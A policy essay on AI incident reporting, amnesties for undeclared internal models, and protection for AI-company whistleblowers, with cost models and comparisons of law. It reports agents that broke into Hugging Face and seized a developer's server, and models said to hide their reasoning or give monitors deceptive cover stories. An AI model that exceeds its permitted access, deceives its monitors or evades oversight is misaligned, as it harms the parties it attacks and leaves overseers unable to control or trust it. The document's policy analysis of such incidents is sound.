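If follow-on costs are $5 million and the fine is California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, a company saves money by reporting only if the chance of discovery is at least 83%. The European fine could reach $600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, which lowers the threshold to less than 1%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds would be higher, but the comparison suggests that California's fine gives a company worried about lawsuits little reason to report.

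A large fine creates a different problem once the deadline has passed. A company that realises it should have reported an incident to the AI Office months ago pays F + L if it confesses, but only p(F + L) on average if it doesn't. With the figures above and a 20% chance of discovery, confessing costs $605 million and staying silent costs $121 million on average. A reduced penalty for late but voluntary reports would fix this. Any penalty up to $116 million would be low enough to bring the company forward, and it would still be much better off reporting on time.

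Leniency is still necessary when companies have a duty to report. A company that is within the reporting deadline needs protection mainly from follow-on costs, while one that has missed it also needs a reduced penalty.

### The White House demands disclosure

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that committed them to layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

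On 9 October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications and other incidents, Trump's new AI task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. The task force called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation" in a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full.

The task force did not identify a law that created the obligation or say what would happen to a company that ignored it. The statement cites the agreement with the companies but does not call it a contract. A month earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found no federal law that generally required such reports, so the demand is best read as political pressure. That pressure can still work, since the federal government can create problems for a company in many ways, but a company's lawyers cannot look up what they must report or when they are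 in breach.

The statement also offered nothing in return. The task force expected full transparency with the public and the victims, cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, and "remediation services" for anyone harmed. It described what Anthropic had just volunteered as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. In the notation above, the task force tried to raise F while leaving every part of L in place.

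The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gave the government 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out its approach. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan cites a White House account that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

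The recipient of these reports may have trouble getting candid ones, because the chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force and the commission can pursue AI companies for misleading the public. Pilots were similarly wary of reporting to the FAA in 1975, so NASA took over collecting their reports.

### The federal practices on control incidents

The day after that meeting, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The terms "control incident" and "near miss" used here come from these practices, which cover much that the state laws leave out.

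As Hoefer explains, an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the developer. In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in a traditional cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. The same event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

The practices exclude actions that an adversary directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This makes the reports more useful for learning how agents behave when nobody is trying to manipulate them. But a developer may not know at first whether an adversary was involved, so reporting first and classifying the event later would be sensible.

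A developer that follows the practices does the following after an incident:

1. It preserves the evidence, including tamper-resistant logs, and reconstructs what the agents did.
2. It looks for the root cause and writes an after-action report.
3. It strengthens its controls before the system resumes work.

The practices also create channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies, but participation is voluntary. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it is a closer counterpart to NASA than the task force is.

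Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, including near misses. It notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A broad definition collects more warnings but leaves more room for argument about what "could have" caused harm. Almost any failed test of a hacking agent might qualify. The federal definition is somewhat narrower because it requires the risk of an incident to have been reasonably foreseeable or imminent.

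### Who would get the relief discussed in November

On 12 November the task force met again, and this time it discussed leniency. Press accounts disagree about who would receive it.

An administration statement, reported by Reuters in a story The Express Tribune carried, describes two separate discussions. Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The group also considered how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also treats these as two ideas.

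Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, instead says the task force urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. Similarly, the summary of LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade press, says agencies are being encouraged to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. If that were right, OpenAI could have asked for relief over Hugging Face.

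The most detailed description comes from a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarises it. According to the newsletter, the task force recommended limiting regulatory liability for companies *affected by* AI-driven attacks. It urged agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also wanted clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements, and stronger protection of critical infrastructure operators from punitive action.

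The 12-month term therefore appears to be genuine, but Emergent, which also dates the meeting two days late, seems to have been wrong about whom it covers. The administration's statement and the newsletter both suggest that the relief is for victims of attacks, especially operators of critical infrastructure. An AI developer might qualify if somebody hacked it, and might even try to claim relief when its own agents take over one of its servers, as OpenAI's did in early July. But nothing in the better accounts suggests that a developer would be protected after its agents attacked somebody else.

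This reading also fits the administration's wider policy. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both prefer to keep AI developers careful through existing liability law rather than new rules. Excusing a hospital or a power company that reports an attack is consistent with that approach, but excusing developers whose agents had done the damage would undermine it.

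Even for those companies, the task force has only made a recommendation, and each agency would have to decide whether to adopt it and in what form. The recommendation does not bind state regulators or stop customers from suing. A company would also want to know whether the 12 months limit when it has to report or when the agency can act. If an agency's flexibility ends in December 2027, a company that reports in November gets very little from a promise that expires a month later.

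### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

Congress has already given companies some protection for telling the government about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them monitor their own systems for threats and give one another and federal agencies technical details of attacks, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or a flaw the attacker exploited.

The act bars lawsuits over monitoring and information sharing that follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Companies value this protection because monitoring could otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance laws. The act also exempts the information they share from public records requests and limits regulators' use of it against the company that shared it.

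These protections apply only to sharing information and do not affect liability for the attack itself. If a bank shares details of a breach, nobody can sue it for sharing them, but customers can still sue it for poor security. An AI developer could probably use the act to warn others about an attack by its own agents, since the targets need the same technical details whoever launched it. The act would not protect the developer from a claim by the company its agents had attacked. The act also does not suit many near misses, because an account of why an agent ignored its instructions is not obviously a technical detail of a cyber threat.

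The act first lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions, the current one ending on 11 December 2026. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in early November that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress for another extension. In mid-November the act was still due to expire. Information that companies share before it expires would keep its protection. Afterwards, a company's lawyers would have to decide case by case whether a warning was worth the risk.

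The timing is awkward for the task force, which is asking agencies to offer companies temporary flexibility in return for reports while a protection with more legal force is close to lapsing.

### Other designs for AI reporting

A GovAI brief proposes expanding mandatory reporting so that developers must report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. The brief also recommends that governments pilot safe harbors, offering leniency to encourage early and candid reports.

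Several of GovAI's other recommendations would make leniency work better. More reliable attribution of agents would help victims find out whose agent attacked them, making detection more likely. Rules about what data developers must preserve would leave evidence for investigators to check. GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to confirm that they do. The FAA failed to follow up in this way at Southwest.

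A pilot is a reasonable way to start, since nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a safe harbor. It would be more informative if the government first recorded how many incidents it was already learning about and how serious they were. Otherwise, a rise in reports might only mean that there were more agents.

Industry has its own arrangements for sharing information. One is the Linux Foundation's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which TinyFish criticised for offering companies no safe harbor. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies involved, and notes that details of how they use the agreement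 are unclear. Both arrangements could spread warnings faster than a government can. But sharing information among developers does not by itself inform the government or the public, and members may hesitate to reveal their best models' failures to rivals.

In Congress, one bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", Merken and Scarcella report. It would create by statute the federal duty that the task force asserted in October without one. It would also go well beyond California's law, since companies would have to report an attempt alone.

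*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a more unusual approach, which creates a penalty by contract. Developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay money in advance, like a bond, and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. This partly solves the problem that companies with no duty to report face no penalty for concealment. In the first section's example, where follow-on costs are $5 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, a company would report if discovered concealment meant forfeiting a bond of at least $20 million. The largest developers could easily afford that, but persuading them to sign would be difficult because a company that expects to have something to hide would rather keep its money.

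### Should a report count as evidence?

The main conflict, which Hoefer describes well, is that the details other developers need to prevent the next incident are also the details a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor needs to prove that the company was at fault. A good incident report covers what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. If lawyers expect the report to end up in court, they will want it to be short and vague.

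*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbors that protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. This could mean only that people can't use a company's report against it, or it might also excuse the company from paying for the incident it reported.

The broad version is hard to defend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework in which the government must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop that gives the other obligations force. Victims also have a strong claim. A company whose database an AI agent copied did not agree to give up its right to compensation so that regulators could learn more about AI. As Eastland reports, it is unsettled whether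 an agent's developer or its user has to pay for the harm it does, so many victims would face a difficult case even without a new liability shield.

The narrow version is more promising because victims may gain from it. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage to a company that has not noticed. If the developer stays silent, the victim has a 20% chance of finding out. A victim that sues wins half the time without the developer's report and 90% of the time if it can use the report. Assume that a developer that reports must also notify the victim.

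| What the developer does | Average compensation |
|---|---|
| Stays silent | $1 million |
| Reports, and the court may not see the report | $5 million |
| Reports, and the court may see it | $9 million |

A report that victims cannot use in court is much better for them than silence, but worse than one they can use. If a use restriction led every developer to report, victims would be better off with it whenever fewer than half of developers would have reported without it. At exactly half, the average is $5 million with or without the restriction.

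The dispute is therefore partly empirical. A use restriction would mainly save developers money at their victims' expense if most developers disclosed as readily as Anthropic did in 2026, but it would help victims if most waited until a journalist called, as Google did. The record is too short to say which behavior is typical.

A use restriction is also not enough on its own. In this example, reporting still costs the developer $5 million, while silence costs it $1 million on average. The government would need to add a concealment penalty of at least $20 million, or at least $40 million without the restriction. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would probably fall far short in either case.

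The government could avoid the need for a penalty by keeping the report secret from the victim as well, since the developer would then lose nothing by reporting. But the victim would not know to change its passwords or warn its own customers, and a more complete database does not seem to justify that.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

US cybersecurity law already has a model for the narrow version. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to make operators report serious attacks. The act keeps a company's report, and any document created solely to prepare it, out of evidence. Everything else remains open to discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's records.

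In an AI incident, this would protect the account that a developer sent to the government, but a plaintiff could still obtain the agents' logs, the engineers' messages and the ignored alerts. Without the "solely" condition, a developer could attach its most damaging documents to the report and claim that they were protected too. GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would also matter, because a right to see the logs is useless if the company has deleted them.

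The after-action report that the federal practices recommend is the hardest document to classify. It probably contains the most candid explanation of what went wrong, but a developer writes it partly to fix its own systems, so it would not qualify as a document created solely for the government. If plaintiffs can obtain it, companies may conduct the analysis through their lawyers, keep it privileged and share less of it. A legislature could protect the analysis and leave the logs and messages available to plaintiffs. A plaintiff would then have to pay an expert to work out what the developer's engineers already knew, but would be worse off never hearing about the incident.

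For a large AI company, a rule as broad as the FAA's, which also covers anything derived from a report, could come close to immunity from prosecution, because the company could argue that investigators would never have looked in the right place without its report. A more limited rule would stop prosecutors from quoting the report but let them use it to find other evidence. Developers would find that less reassuring, and those with the most to fear might still not report. An exception for deliberate wrongdoing, like the FAA's, would matter more here than in aviation, because a company can decide to run a test it knows is unsafe.

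Much of this argument doesn't apply to near misses. If an agent reached the internet and did nothing there, no victim loses a claim when the government promises not to use the developer's report. A pilot safe harbor could reasonably start with these cases. The government would have to decide what happens when a near miss turns out to be worse, for example if a later search of the logs finds a break-in that the first search overlooked. The developer should keep its protection for what it reported in good faith if it promptly corrects the report and tells the victim.

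## Declaring AI models that are used only inside the company

Even if a government received a report of every AI incident, it would not know about the models developers were running that had caused none. California and the EU both ask developers about the risks of internal use, but neither clearly requires a list of the models in use. A developer that doesn't disclose its strongest model may therefore not have broken any rule that an amnesty could forgive.

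### Why a developer may keep its strongest model to itself

Developers usually run a new model in-house for weeks or months while they test and adjust it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the model made its staff four times as productive on average. A developer with such a model can probably build the next one sooner.

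A developer may also hold a model back because it cannot make the model safe enough to sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than those on sale and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which the Hugging Face attack had already shown.

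A government can also keep a model in-house by blocking its release. The Trump administration regularly blocks releases on criteria it has not specified, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. If only releases need approval, a developer can keep using a blocked model internally.

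Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap between internal and public models is, but there is some public evidence that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The companies announced those results but have disclosed less about how else they use the models.

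### What developers must declare today

California's SB 53 requires developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). New York will require confidential quarterly summaries from January 2027.

Developers have wide discretion over what their quarterly summaries contain, so a company could describe its safeguards in general terms without saying how many models it uses, when it started using them or what they can do. The quarterly schedule also leaves a gap, so Anthropic could have begun using Mythos Preview just after one summary and announced it publicly before the next was due.

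The duty also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company that trained a very powerful model and used it only for its own research might have no revenue, so it would not have to send the state a summary, even though its models would be the most hidden of all.

In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in building, overseeing or evaluating other models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, while Meta has not and must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. But the Act's definition of general-purpose AI leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a model it never intends to sell.

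Internal use can still break a rule in one situation, when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. For example, a developer that promises to assess every model before using it widely, and then skips the assessment, has committed a violation. An amnesty could cover such violations, but binding frameworks also give developers a reason to promise less.

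### What researchers want developers to disclose

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions for developers to answer about models that do "privileged" work, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | How it could protect the sensitive part |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; internal models' share of the computing used to run models in-house; where their abilities differ from public models' | Tell auditors and regulators about model families first and the public after a short delay; publish computing figures only in normalised or summary form |
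| Use | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how | Publish general descriptions; give trusted third parties the details of workflows and autonomy |
| Safety measures | The safeguards in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Publish how it trains models to behave; send details of monitors through secure channels |
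| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; worrying behaviours it watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Publish a summary; keep details of access and audits for regulators and trusted third parties |

If that is too much, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a developer monitors and how it would respond to them, the capability gap between its internal and public models, safeguards, and human review of changes to the training pipeline. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

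The list omits how many models are in internal use and how long each has been running. Charnock and colleagues considered including these questions but gave them lower priority than what the models do and who watches them. That makes sense for judging the risk from a known model, but a government looking for unknown models needs the count first, because it cannot ask about the safeguards on a model it has never heard of. Some developers may not have the count themselves, since Charnock and colleagues expect much of the initial cost of reporting to come from compiling an inventory.

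*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a narrower approach, in which a developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that internal use was safe, and could generally cover only the developer's most capable or highest-risk model. Regulators would receive most of the information about insider threats confidentially. This would be less work, but it relies on the developer to identify its riskiest model.

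Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic, since few outsiders could show that a report was false. A better reason for hope is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in 2026, which suggests that developers will show a good deal to an outsider they can choose.

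### The proposals in Washington

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would create the first federal registry of frontier developers. As introduced, the bill would make the registry public and require companies above certain levels of revenue and AI spending to register and disclose their owners. The registry would list companies but not their models, so it could provide new information by revealing that a secretive company was working at the frontier, but it wouldn't show what the company had built.

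That version of the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's internal use when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. A developer deciding whether to declare a model would have to consider that the government might suspend or block it.

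Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has concentrated on the use of AI to build AI. It signed a coalition letter to Senate leaders, which it published in September (ARI, 2026). The signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. The following month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on an ARI framework that would make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models.

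ARI's August blueprint had already proposed one way to do this, based on the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of its computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI output that a human examines, and would file again within four business days of discovering a material change. The blueprint would cover any company, even one with no revenue, that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year.

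The blueprint penalises false statements and missing records, protects companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and bars penalties "for a truthful disclosure alone". The word "alone" means the regulator could still use a filing to judge whether a developer had broken its own safety framework. The blueprint offers no safe harbor from lawsuits and relies instead on a duty to report and on confidentiality.

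### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

A government could instead ask companies to volunteer the information. The US government has tried something similar. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, information sharing and security, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept these commitments.

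The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in material that the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the evidence showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if the evidence was insufficient or missing.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple worst with 13%. Companies did particularly badly on the commitment to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models, where the average was 17% and only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored above zero.

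A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, some of the companies barely develop models, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The study is better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. The public could not confirm about half of what the companies had prominently promised the White House, and the companies were least open about unreleased models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no monitoring system. They recommend that companies report publicly on what they did, perhaps six months after making a commitment.

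### Why confidentiality may matter more than forgiveness

According to ARI's blueprint, developers have an incentive to keep their internal deployments private. In most cases they have no penalty to fear, so their main worry is usually that rivals will find out.

Suppose a developer would lose $100 million if rivals learned about its secret model, and there is a 20% chance they will find out even if the developer says nothing. Silence then costs $20 million on average, and a public declaration costs the full $100 million. If the developer can instead declare the model to a regulator whose files have a 5% chance of leaking, the average cost is $24 million, with $5 million from the risk of a leak and $19 million from the risk that rivals find out some other way.

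Confidentiality removes almost all of the extra cost of declaring, but silence is still slightly cheaper. The government has to make up the difference with a penalty for concealment. If L is the loss when rivals find out, p the detection probability and ℓ the chance of a leak, the developer declares when the penalty F satisfies

F ≥ ℓ(1 − p)L / p

With these numbers, a confidential scheme needs a penalty of $20 million. A public declaration is equivalent to a leak that is certain to happen, so it needs a penalty of $400 million. A government that can keep declarations confidential can therefore set a much smaller fine.

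*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that only governments receive commercially sensitive details, such as current and upcoming training runs. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to developers that contribute their own, which gives companies something to gain by taking part. The paper acknowledges that the two categories can overlap, because a new method for aligning a model may be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

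Confidentiality means the public learns less. ARI would partly make up for this with an annual report that combines the developers' figures, though with only a handful of developers, even a combined figure may reveal something about individual companies. But full publicity could make matters worse. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research.

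The larger objection is that some developers may be hiding their models from the regulator rather than from rivals. Mills's sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a deceptive cover story. A company with such a model may worry most about being told to stop using it, and a confidential declaration would inform the people who could give that order.

### A hypothetical 90-day window

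Suppose California added a registration requirement to SB 53 and gave developers 90 days to declare the models they already use.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who must declare? | Any company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue |
| Which models? | Every model that does privileged work, as Charnock and colleagues define it |
| What does the company declare? | When internal use began, how the model differs from the best one on sale, its tasks, how long it works unsupervised, how much of its work people review, its safeguards and any known control incidents |
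| Who sees the declaration? | A state registration office and an independent auditor; the public gets a yearly summary |
| What does the state waive? | Fines for leaving the model out of earlier SB 53 summaries, or for using it in breach of the company's own framework |
| What does the waiver exclude? | Knowingly false statements, crimes and incidents that harmed outsiders; victims can still sue, and the state can still stop a dangerous model |
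| What about new models? | The company declares them within four business days of first use |
| What does a late finding cost? | $50 million per model, or $5 million if the company comes forward before anyone finds it |

For most companies this would be a grace period rather than an amnesty, because they would have broken no earlier rule. The waiver would matter to a company whose past summaries were incomplete. Without it, the company might register an old model as if it were new, as many Americans did with their offshore accounts. The law should also rule out a second window, because repeated tax amnesties encourage evaders to wait for the next one.

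The auditor would check each declaration against the company's computing records:

1. The company reports how much computing power it devoted to customers, to training and to each declared model.
2. The auditor picks several days at random and compares those figures with the logs for the company's chips and its bills from cloud providers.
3. If a significant amount of computing is unaccounted for, the company has to explain it.
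4. Whenever the company announces a model or a striking result, the office compares the date of first use with the register.

Auditors may soon be in place, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The third step is probably the weakest, because a developer could record a secret model's work as part of a training run, and an auditor would have to look closely at the jobs themselves to notice.

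### Where a developer would still stay silent

With a $50 million fine and the figures used earlier, the developer declares its model because declaring costs $24 million on average, while staying silent costs $30 million. The reduced fine for late declarations also gives a company that missed the window a reason to declare, since it would pay $29 million, still less than the cost of silence. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives different results.

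| Model | Average cost of declaring | Average cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $24 million | $30 million | Declares |
| Well hidden: the chance of discovery is 5% | $9.75 million | $7.5 million | Stays silent |
| Commercially precious: rivals' finding out would cost $1 billion | $240 million | $210 million | Stays silent |
| Alarming: a regulator that learns of it has a 30% chance of stopping its use, at a cost of $200 million | $84 million | $42 million | Stays silent |

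The scheme fails for the models a government would most want to know about. Better secrecy would help with the commercially valuable model. If the chance of a leak fell from 5% to 1%, declaring that model would cost $208 million, slightly less than not declaring it.

No amount of secrecy would persuade a company to declare the alarming model. To change that, the state could raise the fine to at least $260 million or the chance of discovery above about 57%. It could also promise never to stop a declared model, but then it would know about the danger and be unable to act. A more limited promise might be enough for some companies. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order to stop using a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A developer that trusted this process would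 estimate its chance of losing the model at below 30%.

Controls on releases would reveal some models without any amnesty. One of the three bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a company that wanted to sell a model would have to show it to the government first. But if companies keep their best models for themselves, as some of their staff are suggesting, they will not need that approval.

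## Protecting and rewarding AI company employees who disclose

If an internal model alarms a developer's engineers, the developer may be better off keeping it secret. Any of those engineers could tell the authorities, but at the leading AI companies, employees who do so can lose a great deal.

### What an employee stands to lose

The most obvious risk is dismissal. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite self-reported pay figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, and someone who is fired normally loses whatever has not vested. Many of these employees are not US citizens and depend on their employer for a visa. If they lose the job, they may have to leave the country, which makes it harder to challenge the dismissal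 in court.

An employee who discloses company secrets may breach a confidentiality agreement. Federal trade secret law protects people who pass a secret to the government or a lawyer in confidence, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who took part in the violation, for example by drafting a false statement to a regulator, may be confessing to it by disclosing it.

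Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Ganz and Koch recommend that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The company would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the person without the report.

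### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Departing employees expect to lose unvested shares, but a threat to vested ones was unusual.

After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take away vested equity, dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most of the former employees who had signed it. The following year, the sponsors of a federal whistleblower bill still argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements deterred people from going to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

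California has since restricted such agreements through SB 53, which bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The law would have only partly helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to be able to warn the public. A contract that allowed reports to the state attorney general but forbade newspaper interviews might well comply with the law.

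### What the law protects now

The table compares the federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, with the protections already available in California and the EU.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' California staff who assess or manage risk | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with it | The employee can sue, seek a temporary court order and recover legal fees |
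| California's general whistleblower law | All employees in California | A violation of any federal or state law | Government, law enforcement, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with it | The employee can sue for damages |
| EU AI Office's channel | People who know of a problem through their work; enforceable protection depends on EU law governing the contract | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office, through an online tool | National courts, under the EU Whistleblowing Directive |
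| Federal bill (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with it | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

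SB 53's special protection covers few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains servers and notices an undeclared model would probably have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law. A large developer's breach of its own safety framework can count as such a violation.

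The EU's protection has a geographical limit. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce their rights from August 2026. Many frontier developers' staff work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels but would mostly have to rely for protection on American law, or on the employer's promise under the EU's code of practice not to retaliate.

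Under the federal bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employers could not require arbitration or make staff sign away these rights. The size of an award would depend heavily on whether "back pay" includes equity, which the bill does not mention. For an engineer whose total pay is $557,000 a year, double back pay for one year would be about $1.1 million with equity, but between $480,000 and $620,000 if only cash counts. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count lost equity, and want legislators to say so explicitly.

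Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it is still in committee with six cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October, the House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still a committee text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Unless Congress enacts the protections before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

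California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on reports from covered employees, starting in 2027. Ganz and Koch want every authority that receives such reports to publish how many it gets, what happens to them and how long they take. They think the main reason people don't report is that they expect nobody to act. To address this, the EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

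### When the danger breaks no law

Only a few states, including New York, protect private-sector employees who report a danger to public health or safety when no law has been broken. Federal law has long protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic to meet that standard. The federal bill would apply the same standard to AI.

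The difference could have mattered before the attack on Hugging Face. If someone on the OpenAI team that saw test agents on the internet in May had reported it to a federal agency, SB 53 would have protected them only if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI law. Under the federal bill, they would have needed a reasonable belief that OpenAI was failing to respond properly to a real danger. That belief would have been easier to justify in late June, after on-call staff saw no need to stop a hacking evaluation despite a security alert.

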